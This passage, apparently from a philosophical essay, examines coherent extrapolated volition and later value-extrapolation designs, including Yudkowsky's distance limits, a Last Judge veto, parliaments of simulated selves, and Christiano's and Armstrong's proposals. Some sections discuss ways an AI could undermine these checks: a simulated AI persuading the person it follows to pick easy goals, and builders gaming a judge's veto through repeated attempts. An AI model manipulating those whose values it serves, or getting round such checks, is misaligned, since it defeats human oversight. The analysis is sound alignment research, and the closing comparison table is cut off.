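One might try to guard against alienation by describing an extrapolated self to the actual person and asking whether she recognizes herself. If people judge themselves roughly as they judge others, she would tend to recognize the self whose morals she already approved of. If Nora admires her considerate aunt, she would see her true self in a sympathetic Nora, but if she is proud of her bluntness, she would think that this Nora had lost her honesty. Asking a panel of other people wouldn't remove the problem, because the verdict would depend on who was on the panel.

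A recognition test could also approve a change with a terrible history. In Tobia's experiment, Phineas became kind because of an iron spike, which bypassed his capacities for control as completely as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. Participants were still more inclined to call him the same man than when the spike had made him cruel. They were judging whether he was the same person, and might have answered differently if Tobia had asked whether the kindness was his own. But a manipulator who wanted to pass the test would do well to start with changes that the people being manipulated already regarded as improvements.

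The test would have a more limited use. If a person sees nothing of herself in her extrapolated self, that is a reason to find out why, just as a wife's feeling that her husband has become a stranger is a reason to call a doctor. Someone may have modelled the person's values wrongly, or she may disapprove of a change that she would welcome if she knew more. We couldn't tell from her answer alone whether to correct the model or let her think it over.

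How foreign an extrapolated self seems to someone also depends on what she compares it with. Yudkowsky's CEV includes a measure of distance between people's present and extrapolated wishes, and a natural standard for judging that distance is how much a person would change anyway. If a woman of forty expects to be much the same at fifty, a fairly modest extrapolation will look drastic to her. If she underestimates how much she will change, a rule that excluded any self further from her present one than the self she expects to become could exclude the person she will actually be at fifty. Her values might also change for bad reasons, as the nobleman feared his would, so comparing an extrapolation with the change she would undergo anyway can help show whether it is unusually large, but not whether it develops what she cares about.

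## Distance limits in coherent extrapolated volition

Judging whether an extrapolation is unusually large requires a measure of how far it has gone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) sketched such a measure and added a rule about how much a self far removed from the present one may ask for. He was writing about what goal to give a superintelligence, assuming its builders could already make it pursue any goal they chose. He warned that he was still changing his mind about the details.

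### Fred's diamond and Fred's enemy

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. He would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

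One participant in the online discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* thinks it is wrong for an AI to promote extrapolated values that conflict with people's actual ones. The participant imagines someone who wants a blue box without knowing that it contains death, and describes this as a conflict between two values the person already has, wanting the box and wanting to live. Fred's wish for box A conflicts with his wish for a diamond in the same way, so this case does not yet require consulting a second, extrapolated Fred.

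That description is less useful for Yudkowsky's next, harder question. He supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a powerful AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. But some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what either is.

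In another case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts people. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. The machine predicts that this hope will deepen even after Fred stops believing in celestial beings. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

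The later Fred's horror can't support this conclusion alone, because if the machine had increased Fred's hatred instead, the resulting Fred might have been ashamed of his earlier scruples. The reason to extrapolate towards less hatred is that the present Fred already wants to be free of it, like the tactless Nora who admires her considerate aunt. The conclusion would be much harder to defend if he were proud of his hatred.

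CEV extends this treatment from Fred to humanity. Its formula has eight clauses, and Yudkowsky explains each of them.

| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes |
| "thought faster" | Allows more and better thinking. After another week, someone might reach a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear instead of an elaborate rig |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Takes account of how people want their own characters to change |
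| "had grown up farther together" | Includes people's influence on one another, so that nobody develops alone |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leaves options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't made |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Weighs strength and clarity as well as numbers. A strong preference of 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one of 60 per cent |
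| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Leaves out desires that a person would not want her volition to include |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself |

Railton's idealization roughly matches the clauses about knowledge and thinking in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV also extrapolates toward the people we wish we were, which gives it a protection against alienation that Railton's account lacks. But another clause lets the procedure replace itself, and the replacement might not include that protection.

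### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow that down, her volition about bananas is spread out.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person's volition is muddled if she wouldn't want a banana once she had one, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one.
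- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps to it were.

A person's actual decision is *ground zero*. An extrapolated wish is at *short distance* if she would readily agree with it once someone explained it. It is at *medium distance* if she would need extended education and argument before it seemed "massively obvious in retrospect", and at *long distance* if she finds it incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, and his wish not to kill Steve is at medium distance. Yudkowsky suspects that we would put the wish about Steve at short distance too if people routinely modified their own minds.

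Yudkowsky specifies that the present person finds a long-distance wish blankly incomprehensible, not outrageous or annoying, so long distance differs from strong disagreement. Shemmer's prejudiced man is outraged by the idea of respecting gay people, but he understands it, so his informed self may be only a medium distance away. Galaxy Joe's light patterns are at long distance even if Joe has no objection to them.

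The definition also combines how easily a conclusion can be explained to someone with how firm the steps leading to it are, and these can vary separately. Somebody could explain a religious convert's new faith to his earlier self in an afternoon, although no firm step led him to it. A long series of sound arguments might also lead to a conclusion that nobody could explain to Fred. The convert's case is a possible failure of ownership and Fred's is a failure of recognition, but a single measure of distance could give both the same value.

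Medium distance also depends partly on what the person would think afterwards. If reading the novel that turns readers into egoists counts as education and argument, Carlsmith's altruist is only a medium distance from egoism. We could exclude that result only by relying on her present wish to remain an altruist, which belongs to another part of the formula.

### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky writes that if we extrapolate people far enough, we may reach something too powerful and alien for them to comprehend. His main safeguard is that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". A remote self should have a strong ability to warn people that they will regret something, but the AI should require much better predictions and much more agreement before acting on that self's positive instructions.

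He imagines an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. This may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for how quickly a wish should lose force with distance, so this one is invented. Suppose a "yes" at distance *d* keeps exp(−0.7*d*) of its original force and a "no" keeps exp(−0.1*d*). Each unit of distance then halves the force of a "yes" but reduces that of a "no" by only about a tenth.

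| Distance | Force left in a "yes" | Force left in a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 82% |
| 5 | 3% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 37% |

If the cheesecake selves are at distance 5, multiplying these figures by the 80 per cent probability gives their wish for more cheesecake a force of about 2 per cent and their wish that nobody destroy it a force of about 49 per cent. If the AI acts only on wishes with a force of at least 30 per cent, it will protect the cheesecakes but not promote them. With these numbers, it would act on the selves' commands up to a distance of 1.4 and on their warnings up to 9.8.

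The same self issues the command and the warning, and we are equally unsure in both cases that we predicted it correctly. Treating them differently therefore needs another justification, and the obvious one is that wrongly obeying the command would do more harm. If the cheesecake prediction is wrong, people who obeyed the warning have kept some cakes they didn't need, whereas people who obeyed the command may have reorganized their lives for nothing. This justification is weaker when leaving things alone is harmful. If incomprehensible selves forbade a cure for ageing, people would go on dying because of a prediction that might be wrong.

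The cheesecake warning is also easy to accept because it protects something people already have, while other warnings would take things away. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to find present practices that our later selves will recognize with horror as crimes, as people came to recognize slavery. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and living without access to "sandestins". He doesn't explain what sandestins are, which makes this a good example of an alien warning. A parent whose child may no longer go to school, for a reason no one can explain to her, is in much the same position as someone given a command she can't understand.

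Yudkowsky limits this danger by requiring less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. But narrow prohibitions can add up. If each one removes a tenth of the futures that remain, twenty of them leave 12 per cent and forty leave about 1.5 per cent. The distant selves would then have steered humanity into a narrow range of futures through prohibitions alone.

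### Growth that a limit would prevent

A simple remedy is to ignore every wish beyond a certain distance, but the effect depends on where the limit is. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if abolition led to that. Allowing only short-distance wishes would have preserved their prejudice, but allowing medium-distance wishes as well might not have, because they understood what they were objecting to and some might have changed their minds after long argument.

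The asymmetry between warnings and commands suits moral growth of this kind, since a demand to stop enslaving people is a "no". It is less suited to growth that means learning to value something new. The labourer's extrapolated self may love proofs, but if the labourer can't yet understand their appeal, his extrapolated self's wish that he study mathematics is a distant "yes" and has almost no force.

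This need not stop the labourer from taking the evening class himself. After a few years of mathematics, the same wish will be much closer to him. Yudkowsky expects something similar of humanity, and thinks that people's direct votes could take over as they become wise enough for their decisions to agree with their volitions. On this view, a limit on distance mostly restricts what a machine does for people before they reach that point. It disadvantages those who would have benefited earlier, or who never take the class.

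Other limits don't depend on distance. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes may not override. If an idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would carry it out, but an AI with this floor would not.

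A floor of fixed rules protects people from some alien instructions without anyone having to measure how alien they are. But someone has to choose those rules before the extrapolation can correct any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV for this reason, predicting that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### The rules he moved

Yudkowsky introduces spread, muddle and distance as "ad hoc" quantities that he will probably replace with something more elegant. A few pages after the cheesecake example, he removes the rules about coherence and influence, including the asymmetry, from the core of the proposal. People who cite the asymmetry often miss this change.

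He does so because he had confused two purposes. CEV could be a lasting arrangement for people to live under, which he calls a Nice Place to Live, or an *initial dynamic*, the procedure that the AI runs first to find out what arrangement people want. He now intends it as an initial dynamic, and worries that rules requiring caution and compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. He therefore reclassifies these rules as optional features of a Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they don't hinder that replacement.

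Yudkowsky left the earlier passage in to show that he was still working on the problem, and his answers to questions at the end of the document partly restore the safeguard. He says there that he would not object to an initial dynamic with a rule to extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and don't conflict with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, the AI could try one other order of evaluation and would then have to give up. He would therefore allow the asymmetry in the first extrapolation but does not require it.

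The first extrapolation can determine everything that follows. If it has no limit on distance, extrapolated selves very remote from present people might choose the procedure that replaces it. Those selves could restore the limit, but present people would be relying on them to do so.

### What keeps the first extrapolation recognizable

Even without the asymmetry, the extrapolation has to begin with actual people. Yudkowsky writes that it must climb from "the foothills of your current self" and can't descend from above like a skyhook. We can't ask what a wiser Fred would want until we have some idea of what makes him wiser, and that idea must first come from Fred. Each wiser Fred can then revise it, while the AI keeps track of the growing distance. Like Christiano's small steps, this process can drift, and tracking the distance would reveal the drift without stopping it.

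*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that CEV lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise. Fred feels hatred and also hopes to outgrow it, and extrapolation could amplify either. CEV's formula favours the hope because Fred wishes to be a person without the hatred, but this gives little guidance about people whose wishes for themselves are vague or conflicting.

Requiring people to agree might filter out some strange results, such as one person's extrapolated obsession with cheesecake, but it wouldn't help if everyone developed the same obsession. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring people closer together, because many disagreements rest on factual errors or on impulses that people would rather not have. The forum post *CEV* argues that it would drive them further apart. A fundamentalist, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but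 if each could redesign the universe, each would probably create a world that the others found hellish. The post recommends finding what people have in common first and extrapolating afterwards.

One commenter on the post, who writes as though the plan were his own, replies that the extrapolation should give people the AI's concrete expectations rather than a verbal argument. It should model what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same things to happen as the AI does, not how he would scream at a machine that told him God doesn't exist. This would probably reduce disagreements that come from slogans. But if some remained, the rule of extrapolating until medium-distance wishes agree would give the AI a reason to go farther from the people it started with.

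How far the AI has to extrapolate also depends on how much it does. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want "emergency first aid" from CEV, not a machine that makes all their decisions. Fred didn't need years of education to object to a solar system full of paperclips, and most people's present selves would agree with him. A procedure that acted only on wishes of this kind could stay close to actual people. But the initial dynamic also has to determine what should replace it, which is much more like having Fred write the code and so takes more extrapolation.

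### When Fred still disagrees

Yudkowsky accepts that a person helping a friend, Fred, should not extrapolate Fred's volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, but he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

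Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit on friends to a superintelligence. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him, and Fred angrily tells it to stop talking and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. He would restrain friends because they predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good, but a machine might have neither fault.

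But better prediction doesn't make Fred's extrapolated self less of a stranger to him. Fred can use the diamond case to explain why he wants the genie to save his life, since he already wants to live. He will find it harder to accept a medium-distance wish that conflicts with his present convictions, and the rule for friends would have protected him from it.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV gives a hypothetical, idealized state precedence over people's messy present preferences. Yudkowsky would accept only part of this description. He says that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But the AI would still act on the extrapolation, so it could overrule Fred even if he kept his opinion.

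Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a wish to Fred, but the initial dynamic doesn't require anyone to explain it to him. Yudkowsky thinks a CEV would probably harm people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. He would like the rules of a Nice Place to Live to be few and understandable, but he leaves that out of the initial dynamic too.

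### A final human check

As a remaining safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and either approve or veto it, but could not adjust the AI's plans. In the body of the document he is unsure whether a judge is necessary. In a later answer to someone worried about coercion, he says that the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first", though he again allows for whatever other verification the theory turns out to need.

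This check uses an actual person, so it can catch an outcome that no present person would recognize as good. But Yudkowsky also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks something about even a very good future is guaranteed to horrify us, as the twentieth century would have horrified people in the eighteenth. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge would find something horrifying in 95 per cent of good futures and 99 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the judge's horror raises the probability of a bad one only from 50 to 51 per cent.

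The judge would therefore have to look past the horror and examine the reasons. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a six-month-old does not know that it is supposed to grow into an ordinary human adult, so extrapolating its own volition might turn it into some kind of super-infant. The judge might see weeping parents, read sophisticated philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. The judge could err by trusting the philosophy and approving something monstrous, or by trusting the parents and rejecting something that later generations would defend.

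Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, illustrates the same dilemma with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have rejected it because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused to look on principle, a technical mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only 1 or 0, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to steer the outcome. It also warns that the simulated future might contain things that hijack the viewer's mind.

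The check matters more in Arbital's version because it drops the terms spread, muddle and distance. It is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Such a person is closer to Railton's fully informed advisor than to Fred after he learns about the box. The page acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. It also says that nobody should attempt CEV with the first advanced AI, which should do some limited task instead.

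Arbital also proposes a check by extrapolated people. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the project's contributors and let them vote yes or no on the result. If they voted no, it would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they had the power, and the contributors would vote again. A second no would shut the AI down. This check guards against most people turning out to be selfish at heart. It does much less against alienation, because the voters have been changed in the same way as the people they are checking.

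*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* develops this worry about any extrapolated judge with an off switch. A flawed assumption about what a human mind is might produce a judge that knows it didn't really come from a human. Such a judge might feel it had no right to interfere with a human project, and so approve a plan that would be terrible for the person it was supposed to represent. That person wouldn't object either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan.

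A judge extrapolated only a little from the original person may not understand what is wrong with the AI's goal, and one extrapolated far enough to understand may hold views that the person finds incomprehensible. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* denies that there is an objectively correct distance. Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't solve the problem either. The post imagines Dave, who approves of an extrapolation if and only if it results in Dave. The requirement favours minds like his, even if the original person would have detested them.

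The post objects only to relying on off switches, and one of its examples also applies to human judges. If a judge keeps refusing, the builders may decide that the judge is faulty and go ahead, especially if they fear a rival. They could instead keep revising the extrapolation until the judge says yes. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and Arbital warns that after a dozen, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. If every attempt were bad and the judge had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of a yes would be 27 per cent within three attempts and 72 per cent within twelve.

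## Later designs for keeping extrapolated values recognizable

Later designs try to build into the extrapolation itself a connection to the people whose values are extrapolated, which a judge who can only accept or refuse the outcome does not provide. Each design relies on something from the present person, such as her way of making decisions or her current preferences.

The most direct approach is to keep a person's values and replace her beliefs. The comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's post that compared CEV to a chess program describes how this might work. An AI watches a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions, then replaces the model's beliefs with its own and runs the model again. A good model of the man with the bottle predicts that he will drink from it. Once the model includes the AI's knowledge of the petrol, it predicts that he will put the bottle down.

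This works only if the AI can separate the person's values from her beliefs. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If the AI corrects this one belief, the modelled Alfred stops caring whether the robot is happy. In the same essay, Francene is choosing a holiday and prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She may already know all three cities well, so learning more about them needn't reveal which she values most. The comment concedes that a model of real human decisions would be very messy and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

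Arbital suggests several ways to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are similarly circular. We could give her the topping she would pick if offered all three at once, the one she would enjoy most, or the one she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. If her answer to that last question would vary wildly with how we explained the circularity, Arbital recommends using one of the simpler options. This helps guard against the problem Velleman found with the picture and the chart, because the extrapolated answer counts only if it doesn't depend on the presentation, though someone still has to decide which explanations to try.

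### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson use the term "Personal CEV" for the extrapolation of a single person's values. In the design they consider, based on a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a computer simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another.

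Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that this design avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Selves of different ages may disagree, but voting and trading combine their views into one answer. No self lives more than one life, so none has to recall a series of forgotten lives or risk being driven mad by them. The remaining objection is that an improved self might think the actual person better off dead.

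The parliament is more convincing as a source of evidence about a person's good than as a definition of it. If tactless Nora's good were whatever her parliament chose, replacing a simple majority with a two-thirds majority could change what was good for her. As evidence, the vote is more like an opinion poll, which can be informative even if another method would have given a slightly different result. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. However, they describe Personal CEV as a way for a first AI to determine what sort of superintelligence to create, so Nora might have to live with the result without a chance to weigh it as evidence.

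Every member of the parliament developed from the actual person, but some may have developed in ways she would reject. Suppose that in 30 of 100 simulated lives, the altruist reads the novel that turns her into an egoist. If each life gets a seat, egoists hold 30 seats, and they would hold more if the programmers had put the novel in more of the simulated bookshops. Excluding the egoists would require an independent test of which changes count as her own.

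Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry about a "vote by the mad". If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random from them may have an insane majority. If 60 per cent of the lives would do so, a parliament of 11 has an insane majority about 75 per cent of the time, and a parliament of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. A larger parliament represents the possible lives more accurately, but this doesn't help if most of those lives go badly.

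Trading can also produce advice that most members oppose. Suppose Nora's parliament has nine members. Three badly want her to learn sympathy, three badly want her to move to a fishing village, and three want neither. If the first two groups mildly dislike each other's proposals, both proposals lose by six votes to three. But if those groups trade votes, both pass by six to three. The parliament then advises Nora to do both, although two thirds of her possible selves would have preferred her not to do each one. The trade reflects how strongly each group feels, but it is hard to describe the result as what Nora values.

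Members also need to know what will happen if they fail to agree, since this determines what they will accept. According to a note that Arbital added in 2023, Bostrom's original parliamentary proposal gave each member a random chance of becoming dictator. The note credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives far too much power to members who want to harm the others. Suppose 1 per cent of members would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. If the other 99 per cent all want the same heaven, worth 1 to each of them, the value they expect from a random dictator is

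0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, and the hostile members could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

The same calculation could apply within one person if one in a hundred of Nora's extrapolated selves had come to despise the others. A safer default would be to leave the decision to the actual Nora if her extrapolated selves couldn't agree. This would give her some protection from them even though she had no part in their deliberations.

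A reader of Arbital's page proposes to answer Sobel's remaining objection by giving the improved selves only knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources. They would then consider her misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how she could improve her life. This sounds right if "enough time" means a few years of study, but a million years could produce someone as remote from her as galaxy Joe.

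There is also a more general reason to correct an improved self's contempt for ordinary life. People typically feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain, so their preferences can depend on where they start, and such preferences can become circular, as Francene's are. A procedure that needs consistent preferences would have to judge the lives themselves instead of comparing them with a starting point, which might remove the contempt. But this wouldn't help if an improved self had considered Nora's life by itself and still thought it not worth living.

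### Extrapolating before or after an agreement

When an extrapolation covers many people, the result may depend on whether they reach an agreement before or after their values change. Nick Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, recommends that designers build a system to discover what goals we would, on reflection, want an AI to have, rather than program it with a particular moral theory. Muehlhauser and Williamson quote one option from the paper, in which the system first corrects each person's factual mistakes and extrapolates their reflection. The extrapolated people then negotiate a common goal for the superintelligence. The forum post *CEV* recommends the opposite order.

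Suppose only Lena and her husband take part. If they negotiate first, Lena asks for nothing, because she no longer wants a say in how they spend their money. Their agreement leaves him in control, and the extrapolation starts from there. If the AI first extrapolates her values separately, she may come to want her own wages and bargain for them. Extrapolating individuals first partly protects people whose circumstances have taught them to want very little.

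But Lena and her husband can at least understand an agreement they have made themselves. If their extrapolated selves negotiate instead, Lena may not recognize her representative or see why it gave up one thing for another. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that the usual objections to ideal advisors apply to this version of CEV. Extrapolating people separately also leaves out the influence they would have had on one another, which Yudkowsky wanted to include.

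Starting with what people have in common raises a different problem. One participant in the discussion of *CEV* points out that social life makes people's behaviour converge quickly, while their values converge much more slowly and less reliably. An extrapolation based on shared habits might therefore reflect mostly good manners rather than shared values.

Another participant proposed having the AI extrapolate each community separately, so that no single agreement would be needed. Someone replied that this would permanently commit people to living in separate communities, even if they later learned something that made the arrangement look terrible. Lena might also be better off negotiating with her husband's extrapolated self than belonging to a community in which every husband controls the money.

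### Requiring the present self to agree

A longer proposal in the same discussion, called Constrained Universal Altruism, gives present people more control. The AI would act only on what a group's current and extrapolated wishes have in common. The proposal's author suspects we couldn't tell whether the AI had extrapolated us correctly, and wants our actual selves to have some control as well as the AI's simulations of us. The AI also may not alter anyone's mind unless the shared wishes call for it. This rule is meant to stop the AI from pressuring people into wanting things that are easier to provide.

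This design lets both the present and the extrapolated self refuse the AI's help. Suppose Shemmer's prejudiced man wants help driving away a gay neighbour, while his extrapolated self wants the two to become friends. The AI helps with neither. In this respect, the design is more cautious than Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves should have more power to warn than to command. The extrapolated self can stop the AI from helping the man harass his neighbour, but can't have the AI intervene if the man does it himself. The design also rules out much good advice. A labourer who has never been curious about mathematics would get no help discovering it, because only his extrapolated self wants it.

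Requiring present and extrapolated wishes to overlap works only as well as the AI interprets both. For example, Fred asks for box A and his extrapolated self wants box B, but both want the diamond. If the AI compares only the requested boxes, it finds no overlap and leaves Fred without a diamond. The proposal tries to ensure that the AI recognizes the shared wish by having it interpret people's current wishes as they currently want it to.

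Another participant suggests a narrower test for removing a particular desire, such as an addict's craving for heroin. The removal passes if the addict's past self would have wanted the craving gone and a version of him without it, but otherwise almost unchanged, would agree that losing it was an improvement. The altruist's conversion fails this test because her earlier self would have been appalled, even though the egoist she becomes is glad to have lost her altruism. The approving self also stays close to the actual one, since almost nothing else about the person changes.

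The test is less useful for the prejudiced man. If he has been prejudiced since childhood, he may have no past self who would have wanted the prejudice removed. It also concerns only which desires a person should lose, so it cannot determine whether the labourer should acquire a love of proofs.

### A copy with unlimited time

Christiano's 2012 design, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives the present person control over her own extrapolation. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right goals instead of a list of them. As Christiano explains in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the design places an emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain, in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. The AI then adopts whatever values the emulation eventually decides on.

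The design specifies a brain, an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power that the brain can use, and a number that results from everything the brain does there. The AI tries to maximize this number, so the emulated person can determine the AI's goals by deciding how to calculate it.

The AI doesn't have to run this enormous computation. People can be fairly sure that the emulated person would give torture a low score, and Christiano hopes that an AI able to reason as well as people could work this out too. One reader doubts that we can rely on this. The design could specify the brain scan only by a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scan. The definition would still mathematically pick out the same brain, and we could still predict that the person would condemn torture. But an AI that had only the definition couldn't predict this unless it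 could recover the scan from the hash. An AI might therefore fail to serve the person's values even if they were well defined.

The emulation starts with the person's own memories, prejudices and hopes. She can decide what to study, whom to consult and whether to change her mental abilities, so her present standards guide at least the first steps. Christiano expects that she would soon create a very pleasant place to work and probably a community to work with, perhaps from copies of herself, emulations of other people or inhabitants of simulated worlds like Earth. This partly answers a reader who imagined being shut in a box for life to solve a moral problem, becoming mentally ill after ten years and giving the wrong answer out of spite.

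But her early decisions could greatly affect who she becomes. Another objection is that someone with unlimited computing power might start by creating an attractive companion and put off the task forever. A third is that she would have to organize a whole society of emulations while keeping everyone's values, including her own, from drifting. She might manage this better with help, but she would have to choose the helpers first, and they could influence all her later choices.

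Christiano points out a less obvious way the emulated person's values might change. She would probably realize that she was in a hypothetical situation, and he says this discovery would change his own view of how much hypothetical people matter. The emulation could therefore revise its values in response to accurate information about itself, and the revision could still be inappropriate for the actual person, who is not in a hypothetical situation.

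The difference also matters if the person is selfish. One reader suggests that simulated people with selfish values would eventually make the AI care about them instead of the biological humans they came from. This wouldn't require any mistake or loss of values, since an exact copy of a person who wants her own comfort would want comfort for itself. Railton avoided this problem by asking what A+ would want A to want. Christiano's design could ask the emulation the same question, but a selfish emulation might not care about the answer.

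The AI might also influence the person whose values it is supposed to follow. If she tried to predict what the AI would do by simulating it, the simulated AI might persuade her to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Participants in the discussion recommend keeping the AI out of her environment at first. She might let it in once she understood it well enough, but it is hard to know whether she would judge that correctly.

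The design sets no fixed limit on how much she can change from the person who entered. Christiano would let her automatically cut off any calculation that took more than, for example, a million years, so that an accidental endless loop couldn't trap her. But he ultimately wants her to be able to run calculations of any length. He later raised the concern that the design depends on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike existing ones. He considered this concern minor, but it isn't minor for anyone worried about alienation.

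Christiano thought the design was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He hoped its precision would make objections easier to state. Those objections give us a reason not to define a person's values by the design's result. If we can already describe how a simulated environment might corrupt someone, we can imagine her emulation reaching conclusions we would not accept as her own.

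### Combining the preferences a person has now

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies much more on a person's present preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring what someone wants from what she does. The AI does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions and definitions, and the process for combining its findings.

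*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains how the agenda combines a person's preferences into a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of the world. The agenda starts with *partial preferences*, simple judgements that one thing is better than another. Each comes with the mental model of the situation that the person was using when she expressed it. Some partial preferences are about ordinary things, and others, called meta-preferences, are about preferences themselves. The procedure sorts them into levels, combines the highest level first, and updates its own method before moving down.

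Applying meta-preferences before comparing preferences can change the result. Suppose Nora's liking for plain speaking has a strength of 6 and her wish not to upset her friends has a strength of 4. If we simply compare them, plain speaking wins. But the Nora who admires her considerate aunt might want her liking for plain speaking to count for half as much. If we apply this meta-preference first, that liking drops to 3, and her wish not to upset her friends wins. The Nora who is proud of her bluntness might want plain speaking to count double, and it would then win by 12 to 4.

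Both results come from preferences Nora already has, and someone could explain them to her step by step. She doesn't have to trust a simulated self who has lived through experiences she can't imagine. She is therefore more likely to recognize the results as her own, though a long enough chain of adjustments could still produce a surprising conclusion.

Starting at the top gives great influence to a person's most abstract opinions, which she may not have thought much about. Suppose a student says in a seminar that people should always prefer simple principles to particular attachments. If the procedure takes this as a high-level preference, it might reduce the weight of her friendships before considering them. As *CEV* points out, neither reality nor dealing with other people tempers such large-scale ideals, so the student's friendships may be a better guide to what she values than her remark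 about principles.

There may also be nothing to check the finished utility function against. Armstrong speaks of *synthesizing* a person's preferences rather than learning them, partly because a person doesn't have a complete set for the AI to find. If two procedures weight Nora's meta-preferences differently and reach different results, observing Nora more closely may not show that either is mistaken. The designers' assumptions would then help determine her values. She could object to the result, but the procedure would treat her objection as one more preference to weigh.

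### The same people under different designs

The table applies these designs to three people whose values are in question, assuming that each design works as intended and that the prejudiced man's hatred doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

| Design | The man with the bottle | Shemmer's prejudiced man | The altruist and the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing beliefs | Puts the bottle down | Keeps his prejudice | Remains an altruist |
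| Parliament of possible selves | Almost all his selves say to put it down | Depends on how many selves got to know a gay person | Depends on how many selves read the novel |
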